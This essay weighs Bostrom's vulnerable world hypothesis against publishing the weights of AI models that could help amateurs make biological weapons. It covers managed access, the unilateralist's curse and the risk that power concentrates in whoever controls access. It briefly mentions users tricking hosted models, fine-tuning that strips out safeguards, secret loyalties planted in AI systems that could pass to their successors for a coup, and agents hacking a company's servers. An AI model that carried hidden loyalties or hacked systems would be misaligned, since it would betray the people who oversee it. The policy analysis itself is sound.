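# The vulnerable-world argument against universal access to dangerous AI capabilities

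## Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis and open-weight AI

The vulnerable-world argument concerns technologies that would let one person or a small group kill very large numbers of people. Giving such a technology to everyone also gives it to the few who would use it to kill, so universal access can end in disaster even if almost everyone is peaceful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the general idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Writers on AI policy now make a similar argument about whether AI developers should publish their most capable models for anyone to download.

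Suppose a company has trained a model, and its tests suggest that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company can publish the model, or keep it on its own servers and offer access through a service. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, describes a similar situation. It reports that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after testing before release did not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is much weaker evidence than a demonstration that they could. Researchers still dispute how much such models help, so developers have to decide how to release them before the question is settled.

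### Open weights and managed access

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong, since most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. Some also attach licence conditions, as Meta does with its Llama models.

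Developers have many options besides publishing everything or nothing. Bengio and colleagues arrange them on a scale from models no outsider can access, through chat applications and APIs (interfaces through which a customer's software sends requests to the developer's servers), to models whose weights, data and code are published with no limits on use. For misuse, the big step is from the API to the download, because the model then leaves the developer's machines.

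Managed access is access through a service or vetting scheme that its operator can monitor, limit and withdraw. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, has drawn up such a scheme for specialised biology software. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) sorts tools into tiers by risk and sets out criteria for who counts as a legitimate user and how to verify them. Verification is meant both to keep out illegitimate users and to tell operators who their users are, which gives them a basis for overseeing what those users do with the tool.

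After release, a developer has far more control over a model it hosts than over one whose weights it has published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it served from its own machines. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively sycophantic and inclined to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. It could not do this for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published later that year and which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing the model, but could do nothing about the copies people already had.

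A company that runs a model as a service can also check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It can do none of this for people who run published weights themselves. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) suggest indirect signs a company might follow, such as abuse of comparable hosted services or modified versions that appear on public sites, but they concede that these do not fully replace direct monitoring. One of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes the weights of its own models.

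A publisher of model weights cannot ban users, so it relies on a licence to restrict what they do. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the example of Meta, whose licence forbade military applications but whose models were allegedly put to military use anyway. The publisher also cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded, and nobody is obliged to install a new version. Users can switch off any filters that came with the model and retrain it until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual users, though a determined person will find a copy somewhere.

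Managed access doesn't prevent all misuse either. Users trick hosted models into answering requests that they should refuse, and Tse and colleagues point out that customers can override a hosted model's safeguards by training it further through the fine-tuning services that some companies sell. Thieves might also take the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025. The operator of a hosted model does have a chance to notice misuse and respond to it, but how much this helps depends on how well the operator monitors use.

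Several arrangements fall between a hosted service and a public download. *Beyond the Binary* proposes letting only credentialed researchers download a model, and also proposes closed environments where researchers can experiment on a model without holding its weights. Developers can't see what researchers do with downloaded weights, so the first proposal keeps the vetting but gives up most of the monitoring. A developer can also release a model in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI cited the risk of harmful use and first let vetted security partners evaluate its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. It then opened broader access, including an API, and published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. The stages gave Z.AI time to find a reason to withhold the weights, though once they were published, GLM-5.3 was an open-weight model like any other.

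*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, credits open weights with greater transparency, wider testing by outsiders and a less concentrated market. Open weights also let people keep sensitive data on their own premises and adapt a model to a language that the large companies neglect. The case for restriction therefore concerns a small class of models, those able to help with mass killing. It needs an explanation of why that class is different, which Bostrom's paper offers.

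### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that invariably, or by default, destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck because he sees little sign that people have taken special care in choosing what to invent. People cannot return a ball to the urn once they have drawn it.

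Bostrom's main illustration is a counterfactual history of nuclear weapons. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that a bomb could be made by arranging a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right way.

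In Bostrom's counterfactual, Szilard sees at once that he must keep his discovery secret. But he cannot persuade other physicists to stop publishing unless he tells them why, which would spread the secret. Suppose he reaches President Roosevelt, and the government bans nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. Dismissed students try to guess the danger. Some guess right, and some of those talk, to impress a colleague or because they object to the ban. Scientists abroad make the discovery independently. So the government tries to restrict the materials needed for a bomb. It cannot abolish metal, and it can confiscate only some of the glass and batteries, because broken glass lies everywhere and people hide things. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists and people who want to see what would happen destroy one city after another.

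Bostrom gives the story two endings. In the one he calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass. They are under constant surveillance and can be executed on the spot for owning the wrong objects. In the other, law and order collapse, and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

Bostrom's story of easily made nuclear bombs is forceful because it differs so little from real history. Nuclear bombs are hard to make because of facts about uranium and plutonium that no policy determined and nobody knew in 1933. The thought experiment shows that a future invention could be both easy to make and ruinous, but it doesn't establish how likely that is.

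### The hypothesis and its terms

Bostrom's exact hypothesis is a conditional. If technological development continues, then civilization will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make its own devastation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition, which he takes to be the present state of the world, has three features:

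1. Limited preventive policing. States lack surveillance and interception reliable enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something highly illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. Limited global governance. The world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems among states, above all where vital security interests are at stake.
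3. Diverse motivations. A large population of people and states acts from the whole recognizably human range of motives. Many pursue money, power or convenience. A few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, and Bostrom calls these the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom uses "anarchic" more broadly than scholars of international relations, who use it to mean the lack of any authority above states. He also means that states have incomplete control over individuals. Even well-run states fail to prevent every murder, and he thinks such failures would have far worse consequences if individuals had much greater destructive power.

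Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts longer than a decade. Fifteen per cent would be about 1.2 billion deaths in today's population of about eight billion. Bostrom notes that, as a share of population, this is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War, and that world output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. He set the threshold below human extinction because he wanted a level of harm at which even people who deeply distrust surveillance or world government might accept more of them.

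The threshold is still very high. An attack that killed a hundred thousand people would be among the worst crimes in history, but on its own it would fall far short of it.

### Ease against destructiveness

Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability is the part of the paper that bears most directly on access. It is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the actions of the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely. The more damage a single use does, the less easy the technology has to be to use to qualify.

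Two of Bostrom's cases hold the difficulty fixed and vary only the damage. In "moderately easy nukes", a team of five semi-skilled people needs a year to build one bulky bomb with a yield of a few kilotons. Well-funded terrorist organisations would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that this amounts to a vulnerability of civilization. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same sort of team spends a year making a biological agent that can kill billions in a single release, so only one team anywhere has to succeed. Bostrom expects that civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. He points to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect, and al-Qaeda as groups that sought nuclear and biological weapons and would likely have used them.

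Less destructive weapons could also devastate civilization if enough people used them. If an average person could easily make a hydrogen bomb, one person acting alone would still be unlikely to devastate civilization, because carrying hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities undetected would be very hard. But hundreds of people acting independently could do it if each destroyed one city. The risk therefore depends on how many people are both able and willing to attack. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, though he offers no data for the figure.

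Bostrom has little hope of reducing the risk much by changing people's motives. He suggests that halving the residual, the number of people willing to cause mass devastation, might cut the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether devastation would take a thousand willing attackers or just one. The remaining option is to limit people's ability to cause devastation, and access to a dangerous AI model is part of that ability.

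Bostrom's other types of vulnerability do not depend on unusual malice. In Type-2a, a few powerful actors have incentives to use devastating force. In Type-2b, a great many actors each have incentives to do slight damage, and the combined damage is devastating. In Type-0, a technology carries a hidden risk that destroys civilization by accident.

### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. People sometimes cite his paper as though it had shown the hypothesis to be true. Even if it is true, he does not think civilization is doomed. A vulnerability can close again when someone develops an affordable defence, and societies can change the conditions that make it deadly.

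Bostrom's general remedies are extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He illustrates the first with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI software sorts the recordings, and officers investigate whatever seems suspicious. He calls the device the "freedom tag", a name he says he meant to sound Orwellian. He acknowledges that such a system could protect a despotic regime from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose itself on all of life, and that a world government that fell into bad hands might never allow an alternative. He gives no overall verdict, claiming only that there is a reason in favour of such powers, which other reasons may outweigh.

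Bostrom also doubts that secrecy would help much. Keeping dangerous information from spreading may be infeasible, and even where it succeeds, somebody else can still make the same discovery, so he calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure". He sees more promise in controlling materials and instruments, provided they are not already widely available, as glass and batteries are in his thought experiment. For DNA synthesis, he suggests something close to managed access, in which a few closely monitored providers could offer synthesis as a service instead of anybody being able to buy a machine. He also recommends background checks in some laboratories and stricter customer checks by biotechnology suppliers, but warns that such measures cover only some scenarios and may protect only for a time.

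### From the hypothesis to a decision about weights

In his paper, Bostrom discusses AI as a surveillance tool and as a technology that states or companies might race to build or use destructively. He does not discuss publishing model weights there, so deriving a rule about them from his hypothesis requires additional premises.

One premise concerns the uplift a model may provide, meaning how much using it increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Uplift first affects what Bostrom calls ease, since a semi-skilled team might become able to build a weapon that now takes experts. This creates a Type-1 vulnerability only if the weapon could devastate civilization. If the most destructive weapon such a team could build would kill thousands, publishing the model might be a terrible mistake, but it would not create that vulnerability.

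The argument also holds only if the release adds what specialists call marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. If an equally capable model is already on the internet, withholding a second one protects hardly anybody.

Opponents of restriction can fairly turn Bostrom's own doubt about secrecy against the AI version of his argument. Weights are information that can be copied perfectly and shared for almost nothing, and other developers can train models that do the same things. On this view, withholding weights is censorship and will last about as long as censorship does. A defender of restriction can answer that weights are more like the DNA synthesis machine than Szilard's secret, because nobody can produce a frontier model by thought alone. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, so few parties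 could reproduce it, and people can use it through a service without having the weights. I think the comparison with the machine is better as long as training stays that expensive, but it gets weaker each time another developer reaches the same level and publishes its model.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is an example of the complete argument. It considers a system with expert-level ability in virology, whose public release could let inexpert rogue actors engineer catastrophic biological weapons, and concludes that releasing the weights of models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible. Tse and colleagues, writing from the perspective of open-weight development, propose a similar rule that developers should suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line in a field such as biological threats. Both positions apply only to models with such dangerous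 capabilities, which the great majority of models lack.

The last premise concerns the burden of restricting access. Bostrom set his threshold for devastation by asking what would be bad enough to justify mass surveillance or a world government. Withholding the weights of one model is a much smaller imposition, so the prospect of a much smaller disaster could justify it. How much smaller depends on how managed access affects the distribution of power, since somebody has to run the service and decide who may use it.

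## The case for restricting access

The case for keeping the most dangerous models under managed access has four premises:

1. Some AI models will enable an individual or a small group to cause mass death.
2. If everyone has access to such a model, so does the apocalyptic residual.
3. The threat of punishment does not deter those people.
4. A developer cannot take a model back after publishing its weights.

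Defenders of restriction conclude that managed access should be the default for models with dangerous capabilities, and that developers should publish such a model only if they have good evidence that doing so is safe.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, makes much of this argument in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Making a biological weapon still takes a great deal of expertise, and Amodei fears that "a genius in everyone's pocket" could remove that barrier. He worries most about disturbed people without skills, who would gain the most from such help and whose behaviour is hard to predict. He doubts that an attack would come as soon as one became widely possible. But "added up across millions of people and a few years of time", he sees a serious risk of a major attack, with casualties potentially in the millions or more (quoted in Axios' *Behind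 the Curtain*, 2026).

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a blog post from February 2026, criticises Amodei for never mentioning open-weight models in his essay. His defences include training a model to refuse, filtering its answers and shutting out suspicious customers. The post objects that these work only while the developer controls access, whereas with open models "bad actors have access by default". It still counts open-source software among humanity's most valuable public goods and does not support regulating open-source AI today.

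In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026), Amodei writes that open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones because developers lose control of them. In biology, he fears that attackers could move quickly with widely available materials, while defenders would need years. Yet he opposes a ban on open-weight models as a category and instead wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that critics had accused Anthropic of trying to shield its closed-model business from competition, which Amodei denied. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, so his premises need checking against other evidence.

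Mandatory testing is a weaker demand than restriction by default. The two differ when tests are inconclusive, as they were for the developers who could not rule out that their models would help novices. Restriction by default would then keep the model on the company's servers, which a testing requirement alone would not do.

### How destructive small groups can become

The claim that AI will enable a small group to cause mass death is a forecast. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, AI developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern. But their concern does not by itself show that a model makes such an attack feasible.

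The economist Robin Hanson questioned a broader version of the forecast when Bostrom's paper first appeared in draft. In Hanson's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that guns, germs, computer hacking or other means were letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage, though many people in the technology world believed this. He also quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has written with Bostrom, found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. His index of weapon lethality rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

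A reader of Hanson's post replied that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build, and pointed to nuclear weapons in eastern Europe after the Soviet Union collapsed. That is a poor example, since nobody is known to have stolen one and used it. The principle applies much better to published model weights, because someone who downloads them pays none of the cost of training.

Hanson's point that the damage an individual can do has not been rising does not refute Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns inventions that may still lie ahead. In Bostrom's story of an easily made nuclear bomb, that damage would also have stayed roughly level until somebody put the glass, metal and battery together. But without a rising trend, nobody can support the forecast about AI by extrapolating from the past. The support has to come from tests of what particular models help people do.

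Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". Some extreme and unlikely scenarios call for more governance and others for less, and he sees no easy way to weigh them. He thinks existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, citing policymakers' response to nanotechnology scenarios. He would like researchers to look for unfamiliar dangers of stronger governance as well as unfamiliar benefits.

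Bostrom acknowledges the dangers of stronger governance in his paper. He says little about them because he considers them well known, and he warns readers not to infer that he thinks them minor. But he is reluctant to wait for clearer evidence before acting. The Cold War superpowers accepted that nuclear war could break out at any time, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A biological discovery might leave far less time to respond. A laboratory could publish a result, and a week later a blogger could explain how anybody might use it to cause mass destruction. Bostrom suggests that states might develop the means of control in advance without fully using them.

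Hanson's warning applies most strongly to mass surveillance and world government, which would reshape society to prevent something that may never happen. It applies less to a developer that holds back one model after a worrying test, because the developer is responding to evidence about that model and can reverse the decision.

### The arithmetic of wide access

Even if almost no user of a model would kill anyone, a large number of users can make an attack likely. Let N be the number of people capable of using the model, m the fraction of them malicious enough to attempt an attack, and q the chance that a person who tries succeeds. The chance that a randomly chosen user carries out a successful attack is then mq. If users act independently, the chance that none of them succeeds is (1 − mq)^N, which is very close to exp(−Nmq) when mq is small. The chance of at least one success is therefore

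P ≈ 1 − exp(−Nmq).

The expected number of successes is Nmq, where N is the number of users, m is the fraction who are malicious, and q is the probability that a malicious user succeeds. With ten million users and a malicious fraction of one in a million, ten users are malicious, so the expected number of successes is 10q.

| Chance of success per attacker (q) | Expected successes (Nmq) | Chance of at least one success | The same with m halved |
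|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.1 | about 10% | about 5% |
| 10% | 1 | about 63% | about 39% |
| 50% | 5 | about 99% | about 92% |

These are round numbers for illustration, and researchers disagree widely about the real ones. But the chance of a successful attack depends heavily on q, each attacker's chance of success. With ten attackers, at least one will probably succeed if each has a one in ten chance, but all will almost certainly fail if each has a one in ten thousand chance.

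The risk also grows over time. If q is each attacker's chance of success in a single year, and new attackers replace those who give up, a risk of 10 per cent in the first year becomes 63 per cent over ten years. Amodei's remark about millions of people and a few years follows the same reasoning.

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2017) makes a similar calculation for whole civilizations. E is the number of people or organisations able to end civilization, and P is the yearly chance that each one does so. The chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), and the median survival time is about 0.7/(EP). To estimate E roughly, he counted scientists who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000. If each had a one in ten million chance per year of ending civilization, the median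 survival time would be about 39 years.

Sotos's result is alarming mainly because he assumes that a genetic technique able to end civilization exists, that experienced geneticists could use it, and that it never fails (q = 1 in the terms used above). His model shows how quickly risk accumulates once many people have such a weapon, but it provides no evidence that they will have one.

Both calculations also assume that attackers succeed or fail independently. In practice, one difficult step might defeat all of them. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities: either each attacker has a 20 per cent chance of success, or none has any chance. The average q is 10 per cent, but the chance of at least one success among ten attackers is about 43 per cent, well below the 63 per cent in the table. Putting a best guess for q into the formula therefore overstates the risk when the main doubt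 is whether the weapon can be made. Imitation has the opposite effect, because a first attack may inspire others.

### Motives and deterrence

Bostrom assumes that any randomly selected person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, whether out of ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or a wish to see what would happen. He infers from the law of large numbers that a large enough population of users will almost certainly include such people.

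Experience with existing open models supports the weaker claim that publishing a model makes it available to criminals along with everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. That crime presumably attracts far more people than mass killing does, so the example is weak evidence of how large m is for a biological weapon.

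Members of the apocalyptic residual are willing to suffer greatly for their aims, so almost by definition punishment does not deter them. It is less clear how many potential attackers belong to the residual. Deterrence may work on extortionists, who hope to live to spend the money, and on political movements, which usually have supporters to lose. Some biosecurity plans therefore include it. In RAND's interview *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra describes a four-part defence, one part of which is to respond rapidly to an attack and trace its source in order to deter would-be attackers. Bostrom agrees that deterrence makes sense, but considers it inadequate for sufficiently destructive technologies even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught.

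Bostrom's claim that halving the residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent seems to conflict with the table, where halving m makes a much larger difference in most rows. His figure is smaller because it reflects uncertainty about how many willing attackers it would take to devastate civilization. The more people each attacker can kill, the fewer attackers it takes. Bostrom treats each tenfold increase in destructiveness as roughly equally likely, so he spreads his probability evenly over the logarithm of the number of attackers required (a log-uniform prior).

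Suppose that there are a thousand willing attackers and that devastation requires somewhere between one and a thousand of them, a range of three orders of magnitude. Reducing the attackers to 500 prevents devastation only if more than 500 are required. On a logarithmic scale, the interval from 500 to 1,000 covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 2), or about 10 per cent of the range. With a million willing attackers and a range from one to a million, the interval from 500,000 to a million also covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, but the range is six orders of magnitude, so the share is about 5 per cent.

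The formula, by contrast, gives the probability that at least one attacker succeeds, on the assumption that one success is enough. Halving the number of attackers almost halves the risk when they are few and usually fail, but barely changes it when they are many and usually succeed. Bostrom's pessimism about changing people's motives therefore fits a technology that many willing people could use easily. For a weapon that a small group can only just build, every reduction in the number of attackers helps, whether through persuasion, deterrence or denial of access.

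Vetting could reduce the number of malicious users by much more than half. If ten thousand approved people use a model instead of ten million, and the malicious fraction stays the same, the expected number falls from ten to 0.01. If q, each malicious user's chance of success, is 10 per cent, the chance of a successful attack drops from 63 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Good screening should also lower the malicious fraction.

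### Irreversibility and option value

A developer cannot make model weights private again after publishing them. Withholding them therefore has option value, because the developer can still publish them once more is known. OpenAI used this option in July 2025, when it delayed gpt-oss for additional safety tests before releasing it.

A simple example shows how much the option to publish later may be worth. Suppose a developer sees a 5 per cent chance that its model is dangerous, and a year of testing will show whether it is. Publishing the weights would bring one unit of benefit a year for two years, beyond what managed access brings. If the developer had to make a permanent decision now, it should publish unless a dangerous model would cause more than 40 units of harm, because the expected harm would then outweigh the two units of benefit. But it can also wait a year and publish only if the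 model proves safe. Waiting has an expected value of 0.95 units, from a 95 per cent chance of one year's benefit, and is better than publishing now if the harm would exceed 21 units. If the harm would be between 21 and 40 units, publishing now has a positive expected value but is worse than waiting.

Waiting has this advantage only if the developer learns something in the meantime and is willing to publish when the evidence justifies it. A company that earns money from managed access has a reason to keep judging the evidence insufficient.

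People who go without the model are worse off while they wait. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that after OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models. Their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models to help. The article also gives an example in favour of closed models. Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, which it could do partly because it oversees the system on which Claude runs.

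Once a dangerous model is widely available, governments have to stop attackers by means other than restricting access. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, has suggested that much more capable closed systems would probably help governments discover terrorists who were using an older open model. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* quotes him and replies that this would require something close to worldwide surveillance, which no country could realistically set up alone or in time. If that is right, people who fear surveillance have a reason to accept managed access for a few models.

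Option value does not always favour restriction. Supporters of open release argue that managed access could lead to lock-in, an arrangement of power that the people living under it can no longer change. If so, either choice could permanently remove future options, and a developer would have to compare how likely and how bad each outcome is.

### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous model can become public even if most developers would have withheld it. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why, using the example of several agents who all want to serve the common good and can each act alone, such as by publishing a dangerous discovery. Each agent estimates the value of acting, with some random error. If the action is in fact harmful, it will still happen if just one agent overestimates its value enough to go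 ahead, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic agent.

If each of n agents independently has a chance p of mistaking a harmful step for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With ten developers and a 5 per cent chance each, this is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent, even if none of them is greedy or reckless. This problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, is worse when nobody can undo the step, as when a developer publishes a model's weights.

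Bostrom and his co-authors give the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew its mechanism, and each had decided not to reveal it. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that secrecy was letting a security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. They worked out the mechanism and published it because they judged that the benefit outweighed the danger of helping other countries build the bomb.

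Developers of open-weight models are in a similar position, because each decides for itself whether to publish. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks before releasing it, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. The episode shows that one company's caution places no obligation on the next, though it doesn't show that any of them judged wrongly. The paper proposes common standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models and, in some cases, access to weights only for verified users.

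The 40 per cent figure assumes that the developers' errors are independent. Real developers read the same research and run some of the same tests, so their errors probably overlap. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the figure would be only 5 per cent. Commercial pressure to publish, on the other hand, would raise each developer's chance of going ahead.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, until the group no longer acts too often. The members might pool their evidence, hold a vote or defer to an existing institution. Microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for the research. The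 principle implies that if several rivals have withheld comparable models, a developer should ask what they might have seen that it missed.

The same reasoning counts against some forms of restriction. If ten regulators each had a veto over the release of a harmless model, and each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, they would block it about 40 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues point to the veto in the United Nations Security Council as a real case in which one member can block an initiative. A majority vote avoids both biases because neither the most optimistic nor the most pessimistic member decides alone.

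*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, emphasizes a concession in the 2016 paper that a principle of conformity might not have improved on history. Mavericks and whistleblowers have often acted alone and been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought this was wrong. Bostrom and his co-authors answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. In any case, history is a weak guide to a step that could kill millions. Many good leaks can make up for a few harmful ones, but useful model releases, however many, would not bring back the victims of a pandemic.

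### When the argument fails

Besides the four premises, the argument for restricting a model requires that an attacker with the model has more than a tiny chance of success, and that restriction keeps the capability from people who would misuse it.

An attacker who has only knowledge may have almost no chance of succeeding. Sotos points out that nuclear weapon designs are comparatively well known, yet he counts only two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, as able to end civilization with such weapons. Guerra makes a similar point about biology in the RAND interview, where she calls getting information from a model "one small step" on a long pathway with technical, operational and motivational barriers. She adds that the risk is really hard to test from end to end, so the barriers do not prove safety.

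Whether a chance counts as tiny depends on how many people an attack would kill. If q were one in 100,000, the probability that at least one of ten attackers would succeed would be about 0.01 per cent. That means one expected death if the weapon would kill ten thousand people, and 100,000 if it would kill a billion. Hanson's warning about extreme scenarios applies here, because anyone can offset a small probability by imagining a larger disaster. Opponents of restriction can do the same by imagining a permanent tyranny.

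Whether to restrict a particular model also depends on how much it changes q, each attacker's chance of success. If ten attackers would each have a 9 per cent chance without the model and a 10 per cent chance with it, publishing it raises the chance of a successful attack from about 59 to 63 per cent. If they would have no chance without it, publishing it raises the risk from zero to 63 per cent.

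Restriction also has to work. Suppose that q is 10 per cent with the model and zero without it, and that managed access keeps out five of the ten attackers while the other five trick the model into helping them or get it some other way. The chance of a successful attack is still about 39 per cent. To reduce that to 1 per cent, managed access would have to keep out about 99 per cent of attackers, lowering the expected number with access from ten to 0.1. If a rival publishes an equally capable model, even perfect control over the first one protects people only until then.

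## The case for open release as a check on power

Under managed access, somebody has to decide who may use a model, what they may do with it and when to cut them off. Defenders of restriction want an operator to have these powers so that it can keep dangerous models from attackers, but supporters of open release fear them. If people come to need AI to earn a living, run a business or defend a country, whoever controls access to it will have power over everyone else. Power concentration, meaning control of decisive AI capabilities by a few firms, states or people, could then be as hard to undo as the release of a dangerous model.

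This worry applies even if the people in charge mean well. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026) takes the danger of biological weapons seriously and calls many leaders of AI companies thoughtful, but writes that "good intentions are not a governance system". Political philosophers such as Philip Pettit similarly argue that a servant whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could start at any time. The blogger Scott Alexander, who is neutral on open release, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that only open weights can make an AI truly its user's property. He thinks they could make the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs".

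### Dependence on a gatekeeper

In 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy that allowed it to silently worsen some of its model's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing AI system. Researchers objected to the lack of disclosure, and Anthropic reversed course. Konwinski thought the deeper problem was that the company's leaders "assumed the decision was theirs to make". Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* cites the same policy as evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI form a duopoly, with open-weight models as the only counterweight. Customers of a hosted service have trouble noticing such a change because they have no fixed copy of the model to compare with, whereas downloaded weights stay the same unless the user changes them.

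A government can also cut off a company's customers. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, the White House flagged a security vulnerability in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The government then imposed export controls that forced the company to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, which cut off customers regardless of what they used the models for. No government could have withdrawn downloaded copies this way. But if the vulnerability was as serious as the White House believed, the ability to withdraw the models was a reason to keep them on Anthropic's servers.

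Gatekeepers can also charge more when users have no alternative. Any hosting company can run an open-weight model and sell access at close to cost, which limits what the owner of a similar closed model can charge. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, says he would readily pay ten times today's prices. An oligopoly with no competition from open weights could capture much of that difference.

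### Seizing power without soldiers

In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, workers went on strike, and he gave up within days. Anyone trying to seize a state has needed the cooperation of many people who could refuse it.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of those people. They describe three ways in which a small group might exploit it:

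- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. Strikes and mutinies would lose much of their force, and after a coup the new ruler would not even need the loyalty of the plotters.
- The head of an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty. If those systems helped to design their successors, the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and end up in systems that an army relies on.
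- A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design, while everyone else made do with weaker ones.

Open release would help most against exclusive access, since other people would have the same model. It might also help expose a secret loyalty, because outsiders could examine the weights. It would do little against a president who commanded an army of obedient machines, because having a copy of the software would not give citizens drones of their own.

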